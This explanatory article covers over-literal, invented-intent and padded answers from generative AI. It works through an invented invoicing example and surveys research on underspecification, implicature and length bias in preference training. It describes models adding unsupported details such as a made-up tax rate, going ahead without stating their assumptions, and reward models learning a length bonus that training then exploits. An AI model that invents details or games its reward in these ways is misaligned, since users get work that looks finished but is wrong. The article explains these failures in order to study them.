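# Over-literal and inflated answers to short instructions in generative AI

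## What goes wrong when a short request gets a long or wrong answer?

Chatbots, writing assistants and similar generative AI systems run on large language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. People often give these systems instructions of only a few words and leave them to work out the rest. The answer sometimes runs to pages when a few lines would do, includes details that nobody gave, or matches the wording of the request but is useless for the job. People commonly call all of these problems "over-literal", although many have little to do with reading words literally.

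Take an invented case. A self-employed consultant opens the assistant in her accounting software and types "invoice Acme 3 days consulting 800/day". The request gives the customer, the kind of work, the number of days and the daily rate, and a subtotal of 2,400 follows from the last two. An invoice needs more than that. The request leaves out:

- the currency;
- whether tax applies and at what rate;
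- the invoice number;
- the date of issue, the due date and the days on which she did the work;
- the legal details of both parties, meaning full names, addresses and any registration or tax numbers that local law demands.

A bookkeeper who had worked for her for a year would need none of this spelled out. A temp on his first morning would have to ask, or look in the files. The assistant might instead produce any of these:

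- a 900-word essay on invoicing, with a section on cash flow and some tips for chasing late payers;
- a finished-looking invoice that adds tax at 20 per cent, for a total of 2,880, and sets a due date thirty days away;
- a correct invoice (suppose the software had the missing details on file) wedged between a paragraph on the value of clear billing and six bullet points about late fees;
- a page with the title "Invoice" and, under it, the line "Acme 3 days consulting 800/day".

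The page that repeats her words is a literal misreading, an output that fits the wording of a request but not what a reasonable person would take it to mean. It has the right title, but Acme's accounts department could not pay from it. In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), Schneier and Raghavan propose the same reasonable-person standard for their coefficient, which would measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the system did. They exclude ordinary mistakes, such as returning second-quarter figures when the user wanted the third quarter. An invoice for two days instead of three would also be an ordinary mistake.

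The tax rate is a case of invented intent, which means that the output serves a goal, or contains a detail, that the user neither stated nor implied. She didn't type 2,400 either, but it follows from what she did type, and today's date is a fair guess for the date of issue. Nothing in the request implies a tax rate of 20 per cent. That is the standard rate of value added tax in the United Kingdom, so the invoice could be right. The invoice looks ready to send, but if she is not registered for the tax, it bills Acme for 480 that she has no right to charge.

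The answer that puts advice before and after the correct invoice is padded, meaning it has more text than a correct and sufficient answer needs. Padding is the mildest of the errors because the answer still includes the invoice. Researchers have measured how much longer such answers are than they need to be.

The remaining answer, the essay, is a case of invented intent, not of literal reading. The model assumed that the user wanted to learn about invoicing, but nobody who wants a lesson supplies a customer and a day rate. This is a larger invention than the tax rate, because the model made up a whole goal instead of one field. Cutting the essay to a third of its length would still not produce an invoice.

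The common label does harm because a literal misreading adds too little to the request and invented intent adds too much, so a remedy for one can make the other worse. If a developer tells the assistant to stick to exactly what the user typed, the essay may go away, but bare pages titled "Invoice" become more likely. Telling it to use initiative and fill the gaps has the reverse effect and makes the 20 per cent tax line more likely. A word limit trims the advice about late fees but doesn't change the tax line.

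### Why people leave so much unsaid

The consultant's request was reasonable, because requests with this little detail work all the time among people. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation (2025)* notes that linguists regard underspecification as a common feature of human language. Meaningness' *purpose of meaning*, a web essay on how everyday language works, has a one-word example. The writer glances around a breakfast table, a friend says "jam?", he nods and she passes it. If the head of a condiments company said the same word to a finance chief with the monthly accounts, it would be a question about sales. Winograd (1973), in *Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, pointed out that speakers depend on an intelligent hearer to fill in whatever is necessary, and that this makes language hard to model piece by piece on a computer.

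The best-known account of how hearers manage it comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) argues that conversation is normally a joint effort, in which each party expects the other to contribute what the accepted purpose requires at that stage. Grice sorted the more specific expectations, which he called maxims, into four categories, two of which bear directly on the invoice. Under the maxims of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant."

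Grice thought the same expectations applied to physical tasks. If you are helping me mend a car and I need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six. If I am mixing ingredients for a cake, I don't expect you to hand me a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth may be welcome later. Advice about late fees is like the oven cloth when someone has asked for an invoice.

These expectations let a hearer recover what the speaker left out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005, revised 2026) describes a driver who is low on petrol and a companion who mentions a station around the corner. The companion does not say that the station is open, but the driver infers that it is, because the remark would otherwise be irrelevant. Grice called something implied in this way a conversational implicature. In "Invoice Acme", the consultant similarly does not say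 that the rate belongs on the bill, but would have no reason to mention it otherwise.

Grice was unsure about the half of his quantity rule that warns against saying too much, because doing so might waste time without really breaching cooperation. But he also gave two reasons why it could do damage. The extra material may raise side issues, and hearers may assume that it has some particular point. Both reasons apply to padding. If the bullet points about late fees stay in the document that goes to Acme, Acme may well read them as a warning.

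Grice also described a clash between maxims that closely fits the tax line. A speaker may be unable to give as much information as the purpose requires without saying something for which he lacks adequate evidence. A complete invoice needs an answer on tax, but the request contains no evidence about it. Writing in 20 per cent completes the invoice with a rate that the request doesn't support. The system can avoid choosing between completeness and evidence by asking a clarifying question, which settles what is missing or unclear before the work begins.

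Grice was describing people who share a goal and know that they share it. His maxims don't explain how a language model produces text, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics find them too loosely worked out to explain many of the inferences people make. The maxims are more useful here as a standard for judging a model's output, since readers will apply them anyway.

An answer can be true and still ignore the purpose of the question. In an example from a 1986 book on computers and cognition by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, one person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes. The first person looks, can't see any and asks where it is, and the other replies that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

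The reply is true, but almost anyone would call it wrong. Meaningness argues that this is because every reasonable observer takes the question to be about water to drink. In a biochemistry laboratory, where the person asking wants to store a reagent that traces of moisture would spoil, the eggplant reply becomes a helpful warning. The words are the same in both places, so they cannot determine whether the reply is right. In the essay's second version, the answer is again yes, but the "water" turns out to be lemonade, which the speaker thought would do. The eggplant reply has the same fault as the page that repeats the consultant's words. The lemonade is closer to the 20 per cent, a guess at what the other person would accept, presented as what they asked for.

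Schneier and Raghavan think users can't spell out everything they mean, because nobody can list every caveat and exception to a request. Winograd made a related argument about the rule-based programs of the 1980s, in an essay reprinted in Informatica's *Mind <> Computer* (1995). "Is the patient eating?" may mean "at this moment" when a doctor wants to start an examination, "enough over the past day" when the patient has anorexia, and "anything by mouth" after surgery. A programmer can replace "eating" with narrower terms, but somebody then has to interpret those terms.

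McCarthy (1986), a pioneer of the logic-based approach that the book attacked, wanted to defend that approach but especially liked the refrigerator question. He conceded that some of the book's examples caused trouble for existing formal methods, and thought that handling them would require extending newer methods considerably.

The argument applies only partly to today's language models, which do not run on hand-written rules and would usually understand a question about water in the refrigerator in the ordinary way. Part of it still holds because a model can use its skill with language to work out that "invoice Acme" asks for a bill, but not whether the consultant is registered for tax.

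### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

An ambiguous request can be read as asking for two or more different things. An underspecified request has a clear purpose but omits information needed to carry it out. *LHAW* (2026), a project that removes information from long tasks in a controlled way, makes a similar distinction. Each reading of an ambiguous request leads to a different answer that may be complete, while an underspecified request can't be solved until someone supplies the missing information. *LHAW* also describes underspecification as common in enterprise settings, where tasks are complex and users may not know which details matter.

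The invoice request is mainly underspecified, but it also contains at least one ambiguity, because "800/day" could be the rate before tax or the rate with tax included. At 20 per cent tax, the total is 2,880 if the rate excludes tax. If the rate includes tax, the total is 2,400, of which 2,000 is for the work and 400 is tax. When asking about the day rate, the model should offer her those two readings, but for the currency it only needs to ask which one to use.

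Not all researchers use the words this way. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), a study of question answering, counts ambiguous words and references as a type of underspecification, alongside missing components. The question in its title mixes the two, since it leaves unclear which championship is meant and how wealth is measured. Figures for "underspecified" requests may therefore measure different things in different papers.

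In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define underspecification formally. They describe a problem as a set of variables, the constraints that link them, the values already known, and a target to work out. The problem is underspecified if the constraints and known values leave more than one possible value for the target. Its degree, *k*, is the smallest number of missing variables that, once known, would determine the target whatever their values.

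Applied to the invoice, and taking 800 as the rate before tax, the target could be the amount that Acme owes:

amount = 3 × 800 × (1 + *t*), in currency *c*

Here *t* is the tax rate and *c* is the currency, and the request gives neither. Knowing one does not determine the other, so *k* is 2. For the whole invoice, *k* is larger because the invoice number, dates and addresses are also missing. Huang and colleagues explain that *k* describes the worst case, because one answer can make others unnecessary. For example, if the consultant is not registered for tax, the invoice needs neither a tax rate nor a tax number.

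The method requires somebody to know the variables beforehand. That is realistic for invoices, because a business can list the fields, but much less so for a request like "write something nice for Priya's leaving card". Huang and colleagues meet the same limit in their own tests. They do not define *k* in advance for Twenty Questions, where the model makes up its questions freely.

Some gaps in an instruction do more harm than others. *LHAW* runs agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps, usually with software tools) on its altered tasks and sorts the gaps by how the agents perform. It calls a gap outcome-critical if agents consistently fail without the missing information, and has separate classes for divergent and benign gaps. A missing choice of typeface for an invoice would surely be benign.

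*AM-Bench* (2026) also tests agents, and separates gaps in the goal, in the context and in the constraints, meaning the limits that the work has to respect. It compares each with a fully specified version of the task:

- With the goal underspecified, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points. Some of those runs had paused to ask for information, so not all of the drop is failure.
- Gaps in the context made the agents use about 66,600 more tokens on average (tokens are the units of text that a model processes) and did not improve their success. Hunting for the right data source is one plausible reason.
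- With constraints underspecified, completion fell by only 2.1 points, while compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0.

The result for constraints is the worrying one for a business, because the agent delivers work that looks finished but breaks a rule the request never mentioned. Such rules include those for tax treatment, payment terms and invoice numbering. *AM-Bench* uses agent tasks rather than six-word requests for a document, so the sizes of these effects may not transfer, but the pattern closely matches the invoice with the made-up tax rate.

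The benchmark also separates missing information from ambiguous information, and missing information reduced success more. When goals or context were missing, models used about 7,200 and 15,100 fewer tokens, respectively, than when they were ambiguous, but completion fell.

People are more likely to catch such an error if the system mentions the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) gave underspecified queries to research agents, which search for material and write up an answer, without warning them that anything might be missing. Every agent's most common response was to go ahead without acknowledging the gap, rather than state an assumption and go ahead, or ask for clarification. The paper suggests that the gaps the agents didn't mention may have been mild enough for them to infer a plausible reading, which would be partly reassuring.

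Even so, stating the assumption matters on an invoice. The tax figure is just as unsupported when the assistant adds "I have assumed tax at 20 per cent", but the consultant has a chance to correct it before Acme sees it.

### What reaches the model

Tokens are words or parts of words. A language model computes the probability of each possible next token from the tokens so far. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer ends.

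The prompt is all the text the model receives before it starts to answer. It includes the user's message and may include earlier messages or documents that the application adds. It usually also includes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the application's developer gives the model before any user message. The consultant would not normally see the system prompt. In her accounting software, it could contain her business name, her tax status and the next free invoice number, or only one sentence telling the model to be a helpful assistant.

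Developers train the model earlier, in stages. In pretraining, they adjust it to better predict the next token across a very large body of text, which includes both invoices and a lot of writing about invoices. In preference training, they train it further on judgements of which of two answers is better, which makes it more likely to produce the kind of answer the judges chose.

Both stages normally end before the consultant types anything. Unless her tax status and Acme's address were in the training text, the model can get them only from the prompt or from lookup results that the application adds to the prompt.

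## How does a model fill in what a request leaves out?

A language model can produce an answer even when the request leaves out information it needs. Suppose its answer to the consultant's request has reached "Tax rate:". The prompt doesn't contain the rate, but the model still assigns probabilities to the next token based on its training. If most of the invoices it trained on had 20 per cent in that place, it will probably write "20". It could also leave a blank, insert a placeholder or ask the consultant, but only if training has made those continuations probable enough.

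A shorter request leaves more of these choices to learned defaults, the continuations that training made most probable after similar prompts. These defaults determine the layout, the tone, the tax line and whether the answer is an invoice at all. They also determine the length, which length bias (the tendency of judges to favour longer answers) strongly influences.

### A sum over readings

The model has to get two things right: what kind of request this is, and what to write if it is that kind. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates them by writing the probability of an output as a sum over the possible readings of the prompt:

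p(y|x) = Σ p(reading|x) · p(y|x, reading)

The probability of an output *y* given a prompt *x* is a weighted sum of the probabilities of *y* under each possible reading of the prompt. Each reading's weight is its probability given *x*.

The numbers below are invented. The output *y* is any answer that contains a finished invoice with tax at 20 per cent. The second reading gets 0.20 because a guide to invoicing may end with a sample that uses the consultant's figures.

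| Reading | Weight | Chance of *y* under this reading | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the invoice | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Explain how to make one | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Write about invoicing | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.47 |

With these numbers, 47 answers in 100 would contain an invoice with the unsupported tax rate. The essay comes from the 0.15. Of the 60 answers that start from the right reading, 42 still have the wrong kind of tax line, so a developer who fixed only the choice of reading would still have most of the bad invoices.

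*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment* points out that any distribution fits the formula, if only by counting a single reading, so the formula can't show that a model holds a list of readings internally. Xie and Liang (2021) made a stronger claim in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They argued that a model has to infer what sort of document it is reading to predict the next token of a coherent document, and that it can use the same ability to work out the task from a prompt. They proved when this happens for idealised training text generated by a mixture of simple statistical processes, and saw similar behaviour in models trained on a small synthetic dataset.

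Commercial models train on much messier text. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) still lists two questions as open: how a model acquires such concepts in training, and how the examples in a prompt lead it to the right one. So the sum is a good way to think about the invoice, but a fairly weak guide to what the network does.

### How surrounding text moves the weights

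*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats the text in a prompt as evidence about which concept applies. When new text is added, Bayes' rule multiplies each concept's weight by how likely that text would be under the concept, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose the consultant adds "Their accounts team needs it by Friday." Someone who wants an invoice is much more likely to write this than someone who wants a lesson or an article, say by a ratio of 30 to 2 to 1. Multiplying these numbers by the earlier weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 gives 18, 0.5 and 0.15. Dividing each product by their sum, 18.65, gives new weights of about 0.965 for the invoice, 0.027 for the lesson and 0.008 for the article.

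The sentence has also made the tax error more common. The chance of an invoice with 20 per cent tax is now 0.965 × 0.70 + 0.027 × 0.20, or about 0.68, up from 0.47. More of the answers are invoices, but the same share of those invoices have the made-up rate because the sentence gives no information about tax. "I'm not registered for VAT" would lower the 0.70.

Text that the user never sees can shift weight to the wrong reading. Suppose the system prompt describes the assistant as a friendly coach who helps small businesses understand their finances, and this description fits the three readings in the ratio 1 to 4 to 2. The weight on explaining then rises to 0.53, and the weight on making the invoice falls to 0.32. Stored memory (notes the application keeps from earlier conversations) could have the same effect if last week's conversation was about a blog post on late payment. A retrieved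 document, which the application looks up and adds to the prompt, might leave the choice of reading unchanged but introduce wrong details. For example, an old invoice from a year when the consultant was registered for tax would make 20 per cent tax look well supported.

Those cases are made up, but programming tasks offer some evidence that accurate detail can mislead a model. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examined cases where a vaguer prompt led to better code. Domain terms, names and constraint lines in the original prompt had triggered a memorised solution to a different problem. In 39 per cent of the cases it classified, lines stating constraints led the model to read its input in the format of a well-known coding-practice site, which didn't match the real input. In another 35 per cent, a numerical limit led it to use a shortcut that didn't apply.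 Removing the line fixed the program. For an invoice, the equivalent would be a true and relevant phrase that appears mostly in other kinds of document.

### One reading, many times over

If three readings of the request had weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and the software picked tokens in proportion to their probabilities, ten attempts at the invoice would produce about six invoices and four other things. A developer who ran the request ten times would notice the variation, but real models often produce the same reading every time.

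Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this on programming tasks, where running the code shows which reading the model took. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B several collections of tasks, both in their original form and in versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. For each task, they generated up to ten programs and ran them on the same inputs. If all the programs behaved alike, they counted the task as collapsed onto one reading.

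On the altered versions of MBPP, a set of 378 short Python problems, 50 to 73 per cent of tasks collapsed to a single reading, depending on the model and the kind of alteration. All ten programs agreed and failed in 23 to 55 per cent of the altered tasks, compared with 10 to 11 per cent of the originals. One of the original tasks asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of either kind, but the hidden tests required the largest whole number.

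Ten samples can miss a rare reading. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it takes about 300 samples to be 95 per cent confident that any other reading has less than a 1 per cent chance. The gaps they studied were also introduced deliberately. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, the alterations barely changed the rate of wrong collapse, and the descriptions still included sample inputs and outputs, which make up for some of what the wording leaves out.

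The software's temperature setting also matters because it controls how much chance enters the choice of tokens. At a low temperature, the software nearly always takes the most probable token, so a reading with a weight of 0.60 may appear almost every time. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 cut GPT-4.1-mini's rate of wrong collapse on the original MBPP tasks only from 15.1 to 10.3 per cent.

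To the user, the model's guess looks like confidence. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) write that models often commit to one interpretation without saying so. They trained models to give a single answer that lists the possible readings, each with its own result. For the consultant's "800/day", such an answer would give an invoice total for each reading of the rate.

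### Recovering what people imply

Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, tested how well models pick the reading that a person would pick. They wrote 30 messages similar to "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing", which contains no question but which anyone at a help desk would take as a request for help. Some messages hinted that the writer wanted information, some hinted at a wish for guidance, and some mainly expressed a feeling. Hota and Jokinen asked 51 people and five models to sort the messages, and used the most common human answer as the reference.

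GPT-4o matched the most common human answer on 26 of the 30 messages and GPT-4 on 22. GPT-3.5 matched it on 10, the number expected from guessing among three options. On the median message, only about 72 per cent of people chose the most common answer, so 26 is a good score. However, the set of messages was small, and the researchers wrote them to fit their own categories.

In their next experiment, which is more useful to developers, the researchers gave models a short definition of the kind of intent behind each message. 84 people rated these answers as more relevant and higher in quality than answers written without the definition. In terms of the sum, the definition put nearly all the weight on one reading before the model began to write. An accounting application can indicate intent in a similar way with a button marked "New invoice".

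Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, gave newer models a harder test. They kept a question fixed, changed the situation around it, and asked which of five comments the speaker was implying. For example, when a timid guest asks a host beside an open window "Don't you feel cold?", the guest means "please close the window". On 400 difficult items, OpenAI's o3 did best of the models with 67 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65 and GPT-5 scored 62, while people averaged 88.

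That gap probably exaggerates the weakness. An answer counted as correct if at least four of five people had chosen it, which favours people, and the researchers picked many of the items because models and people disagreed on them. On the full set, GPT-4o reached 82 per cent.

The mistakes matter more than the scores because most of them were not overly literal. In one item, a confident older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer, but the model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent with a sheepish expression asks a child to turn the volume down, and the model read an apology into the request. Arai and Ren call this over-commitment, meaning that the model picks a reading that the details allow but don't justify. The 20 per cent tax line has the same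 fault. Arai and Ren note that earlier benchmarks had repeatedly found the opposite bias, towards literal readings.

Telling the models to be cautious helped the small ones. Under the best of the revised prompts, GPT-5-nano's score on the full set rose from 41 to 73 per cent and GPT-5-mini's from 71 to 81, but the larger models' scores hardly changed.

In both of these tests, a model chooses from a list, so it could pass them and still respond to "invoice Acme" with an essay about invoicing. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) proposes a measure based on the model's outputs. It splits the variation in the responses into three shares: the share due to differences in intent, the share due to different wordings of the same intent, and the rest. If a model follows intent, the first share should be large and the second small. A developer could try "invoice Acme", "bill Acme" and "Acme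 owes me for" with the same figures, add "how do I invoice a customer?", and run each several times. If the answers to the three invoice requests differ from each other about as much as they differ from the answers to the question, the model is responding to wording.

### What models supply without being told

Even when a model understands a request correctly, it has to fill in the details, and the best measurements are of this step. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that developers write for applications and counted how often a model met a requirement the prompt had left out.

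The researchers chose three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They compiled 20 plausible requirements for each, 60 in all. Some came from existing prompts, some from a model asked to brainstorm what could go wrong, and some from a model's analysis of faulty outputs. Three people then reviewed the requirements, and any that at least one of them considered important were kept. One requirement was that the output "must not use Markdown syntax", and another was that it warn about weather that might affect the user's plans.

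To compare stated with unstated requirements fairly, the researchers needed prompts of equal complexity. They arranged the 20 requirements for a task in a ring and gave each prompt a one-line description of the task plus ten consecutive requirements. Each prompt's requirements started one place further round the ring than the last, so every requirement appeared in half the prompts.

Each requirement had its own validator, which checked whether an output met it. Some validators were short programs, and the others were LLM judges (language models that grade another model's output) that followed a written plan. A person reviewed 1,095 of the judgements and agreed with 95.6 per cent of them.

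The main run used Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. When a prompt left a requirement out, average accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent. But in 41.1 per cent of cases the models still met the unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time, which Yang and colleagues count as guessing it. The rate depended heavily on the kind of requirement:

| Kind of requirement | Guessed when unstated |
|---|---|
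| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every input | 53.2% |
| Conditional | 22.9% |

A conditional requirement applies only in some situations. For example, a reminder about visas matters only for a trip abroad. The 22.9 per cent figure is, if anything, generous, because the judges were told to pass an output whenever the condition didn't arise.

The invoice fits this pattern well. Without being asked, a model will mostly get the format right, including the title, a neat table and the position of the total. But "Add tax only if the seller is registered" is a conditional rule, so an invoice built from defaults will tend to look right but get the tax wrong, where the consultant is least likely to spot the error at a glance.

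Developers didn't seem to know which requirements to write down. Models met 65.2 per cent of the requirements taken from existing prompts without being given them, so developers had often written down what the model would have done anyway. Only 14.3 per cent of the requirements in those prompts were conditional, compared with 40 per cent of the whole set.

Whether a model met an unstated requirement also depended on which other requirements were in the prompt. Accuracy on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as accuracy on stated ones. The gap widened after the researchers removed requirements that conflicted with each other, with a standard deviation of over 7 per cent for unstated requirements and 0.8 per cent for stated ones. A developer who adds a line about the company's tone of voice may therefore change how the model handles the tax line.

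### Why updates break the unstated parts

Yang and colleagues then compared three versions of GPT-4o from 2024 and three releases of Llama 3. Accuracy usually changed little or improved after an update, but it fell in 22.9 per cent of cases. Falls of more than 20 per cent affected 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for product descriptions to be easy to skim, those from the August version of GPT-4o were 48 per cent less likely to be so than those from the May version.

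One explanation is that developers work on instruction following, so a new version of a model tends to be at least as good at doing what the prompt states. Nothing keeps the model's defaults the same, however. Retraining changes what the model does when the prompt leaves something unspecified, so an application that relied on an old default loses it even if its prompt stays the same.

Such a loss is also hard to notice. Yang and colleagues work out how many outputs a developer must read to come across a violation at least once with probability *P*:

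N = log(1 − *P*) / log(1 − *r* · *v* · *n*)

Here *r* is the share of inputs to which the requirement applies, *v* is how often the model breaks it when it does apply, and *n* is the chance that the reader notices. Suppose one user in five is not registered for tax, the assistant adds tax to half of those users' invoices, and the developer always notices the error. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one bad invoice, the developer has to read 29 invoices. If the developer notices only half of the errors, the number rises to 59. Few people read that many after every update, which is a reason to use regression testing, where the same checks are run again after each change.

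### Why stating everything also hurt

A user can write all the requirements down, but the models tested met each one less reliably when the prompt contained many. Given one requirement at a time, they met it 98.7 per cent of the time on average. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 79.7 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B.

Some requirements conflicted with each other, such as making an explanation accessible to a beginner and describing the code's error handling. Accuracy also fell on requirements with no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's accuracy on "use analogies and examples" dropped by 81.3 per cent when the prompt contained many requirements. Yang and colleagues attributed this to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

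That is a reason to choose what to state, and some software can help with the choice. The researchers started from the 19-requirement prompts on Llama-3.3-70B and tried two existing prompt optimisers, programs that rewrite a prompt to improve its results. These helped on two tasks and slightly hurt on travel advice. They then built two of their own:

- The first took one of the existing optimisers and scored its attempts with the validators, so that it could see which requirements an output had missed. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on average.
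- The second left the wording alone and searched for the best subset of requirements to include. It gained 3.8 points and cut the prompt's length by 41 to 45 per cent.

The average of the two is the paper's headline gain of 4.8 per cent. The gain was uneven, and both methods improved travel advice by less than one point. Part of the gain may also come from spending more on optimisation. On the code task, the researchers gave the ordinary optimiser the same dollar budget as the first of their own methods, which allowed it 60 rounds instead of 9. It finished only 0.2 per cent behind, though it took 2.8 times as long. I think the shorter prompts are the more reliable result, because they show that a good part of a typical prompt is unnecessary.

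### Does it still hold?

The models in the main runs date from 2024 and early 2025, and there seems to be no independent replication. Yang and colleagues repeated the work on health advice and lesson planning, and found the same pattern in a newer reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy was 83.6 per cent for stated requirements and 59.5 per cent for unstated ones. Large regressions were again about twice as common for unstated requirements (4.3 against 2.3 per cent). The models guessed only 25.1 per cent of what the prompts left out, well below the original 41.1 per cent, so the exact rate depends on the task and can't be assumed to apply to invoices.

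In the new figures, long prompts also reduced accuracy less than leaving a requirement out. Average accuracy fell from 95.0 per cent with one requirement in the prompt to 78.5 per cent with 19, still well above the 59.5 per cent for requirements that the prompt didn't mention. If the tax rule matters, it is therefore safer to include it, even if that makes the prompt crowded.

### When the missing fact is nowhere in the prompt

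Real users leave out more than developers do. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions that people had posted with a picture on Korean websites, such as "How do I remove this?" beside a photo of a ceiling fitting. They paired each question with a rewrite that spelled out what the poster meant, and tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text. A judge model marked each answer against a short checklist.

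GPT-5 scored 48.0 per cent on the original questions and 57.6 on the rewrites. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 48.5 to 56.7, and the small GPT-5-Nano doubled its score, from 21.2 to 43.0. In a pilot with 100 English questions the gains were smaller, between 3.2 and 6.6 points.

Some of that gain comes from easier recognition rather than clearer wording. The rewrites put details from the picture into words and sometimes named the product or game it showed, so the model had less to recognize. For example, a question about "those 3 baby dragons" became one that named the game and the quest. The rest of the gain comes from knowing what the person wanted.

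With web search, GPT-5 reached 55.6 per cent on the original questions, still below its score on the rewrites without search. Choi and colleagues explain that "How do I do this?" contains nothing to search for, so a model has to work out what the person means before a search can help. With search, GPT-5 scored 59.7 per cent on the rewrites.

The invoice request names Acme, which can be looked up, but the useful place to look is the accounting software's own records, because a web search won't turn up the consultant's next invoice number. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) similarly finds that underspecified text prompts cause large drops in performance, which are hard to reduce without knowing what the user knows. The paper proposes working out a list of what users should include for each type of task. Users who followed the lists got average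 gains of between 15 and 82 per cent. When models used the lists to ask for what was missing, the share of programs that were right first time rose by 33 percentage points on an incomplete version of the MBPP problems.

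## Why is the answer longer than the request needs?

Missing facts can't be the whole explanation for padding. Even if the accounting software supplies everything the consultant left out, and the assistant can write a correct invoice without guessing, it may still add advice about billing and late fees. Most research on the problem points to preference training, because the judgements used in it tend to favour longer answers. Another explanation is that models write more when they are uncertain.

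### How preference training can reward length

From the choices that people or LLM judges make between pairs of answers, developers usually train a reward model. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, which should be higher for the answer that the judges chose. Most reward models, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) explains, use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

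P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns the difference between them into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

The training data records which answers judges chose but not why. If judges pick longer answers more often, the reward model can fit the data by adding a bonus for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different reward functions explain the same comparisons, so a feature that only accompanies quality can look the same as one that is part of it. Longer answers often contain more useful information, which makes length an easy shortcut to learn.

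The invoice shows how little bonus it takes. The numbers here are invented. Answer A is the plain invoice, with 100 words and a quality of 2.0. Answer B is the same invoice with the advice around it, which makes 400 words, and its quality is 1.7 because the consultant has to delete the advice before sending it. A reward model that measured only quality would give A a probability of σ(0.3), or 0.57. Now add a learned bonus of 0.2 for every 100 words:

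r_A = 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.2

r_B = 1.7 + 0.8 = 2.5

P(A preferred to B) = σ(2.2 − 2.5) = σ(−0.3) = 0.43

The slightly worse answer now wins, though only narrowly. The next stage of training widens the gap. Developers typically use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model towards answers with high rewards and penalises it for moving too far from its starting point. Lamparth and colleagues give the standard result for a model that reaches the best possible balance between the two:

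new probability of *y* ∝ old probability of *y* × exp(r(*y*) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, B's lead of 0.3 multiplies its odds against A by e³, or about 20. A model that initially wrote the two answers equally often would end up writing the padded one about 95 times in 100. Without the length bonus, the same training would have favoured the plain invoice by the same margin.

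### What researchers found in 2023 and 2024

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from length. A reward based only on answer length reproduced most of the improvement that reinforcement learning had brought over models trained only on example answers. With ordinary rewards, the study found that scores rose during training largely because answers got longer, and it identified the reward models as the main source of the problem.

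*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports how much longer a Chinese chatbot's replies became after training on human preferences. Replies were 75 tokens longer after PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, than those from the version trained only on example answers. They were 110 tokens longer after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. GPT-4 graded the results, and longer replies may explain part of the improvement in creative writing scores, according to the paper.

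GPT-4 was a doubtful grader for this purpose. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger et al., 2026) reviews several studies from those years in which GPT-4 favoured the longer of two answers of similar quality. In one of them, Chiang and Lee (2024) gave models questions whose answers were already in the prompt. The models still wrote out long calculations, which sometimes led them to a wrong answer. GPT-4 tended to prefer the long answer even when it was wrong and the short one was right.

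Dubois and colleagues responded in 2024 with a length-controlled win rate for AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark in which an LLM judge chooses between chatbots' answers. They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice partly from the difference in length, then removed the length term to estimate what the judge would have chosen if the answers were equally long. In the invoice example, quality contributes 0.3 in favour of A and length contributes 0.6 in favour of B. Setting the length term to zero brings A's probability back to 0.57. The adjusted scores agreed better with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote. However, adjusting the scores does not shorten the answers of a model that developers have already trained to write long ones.

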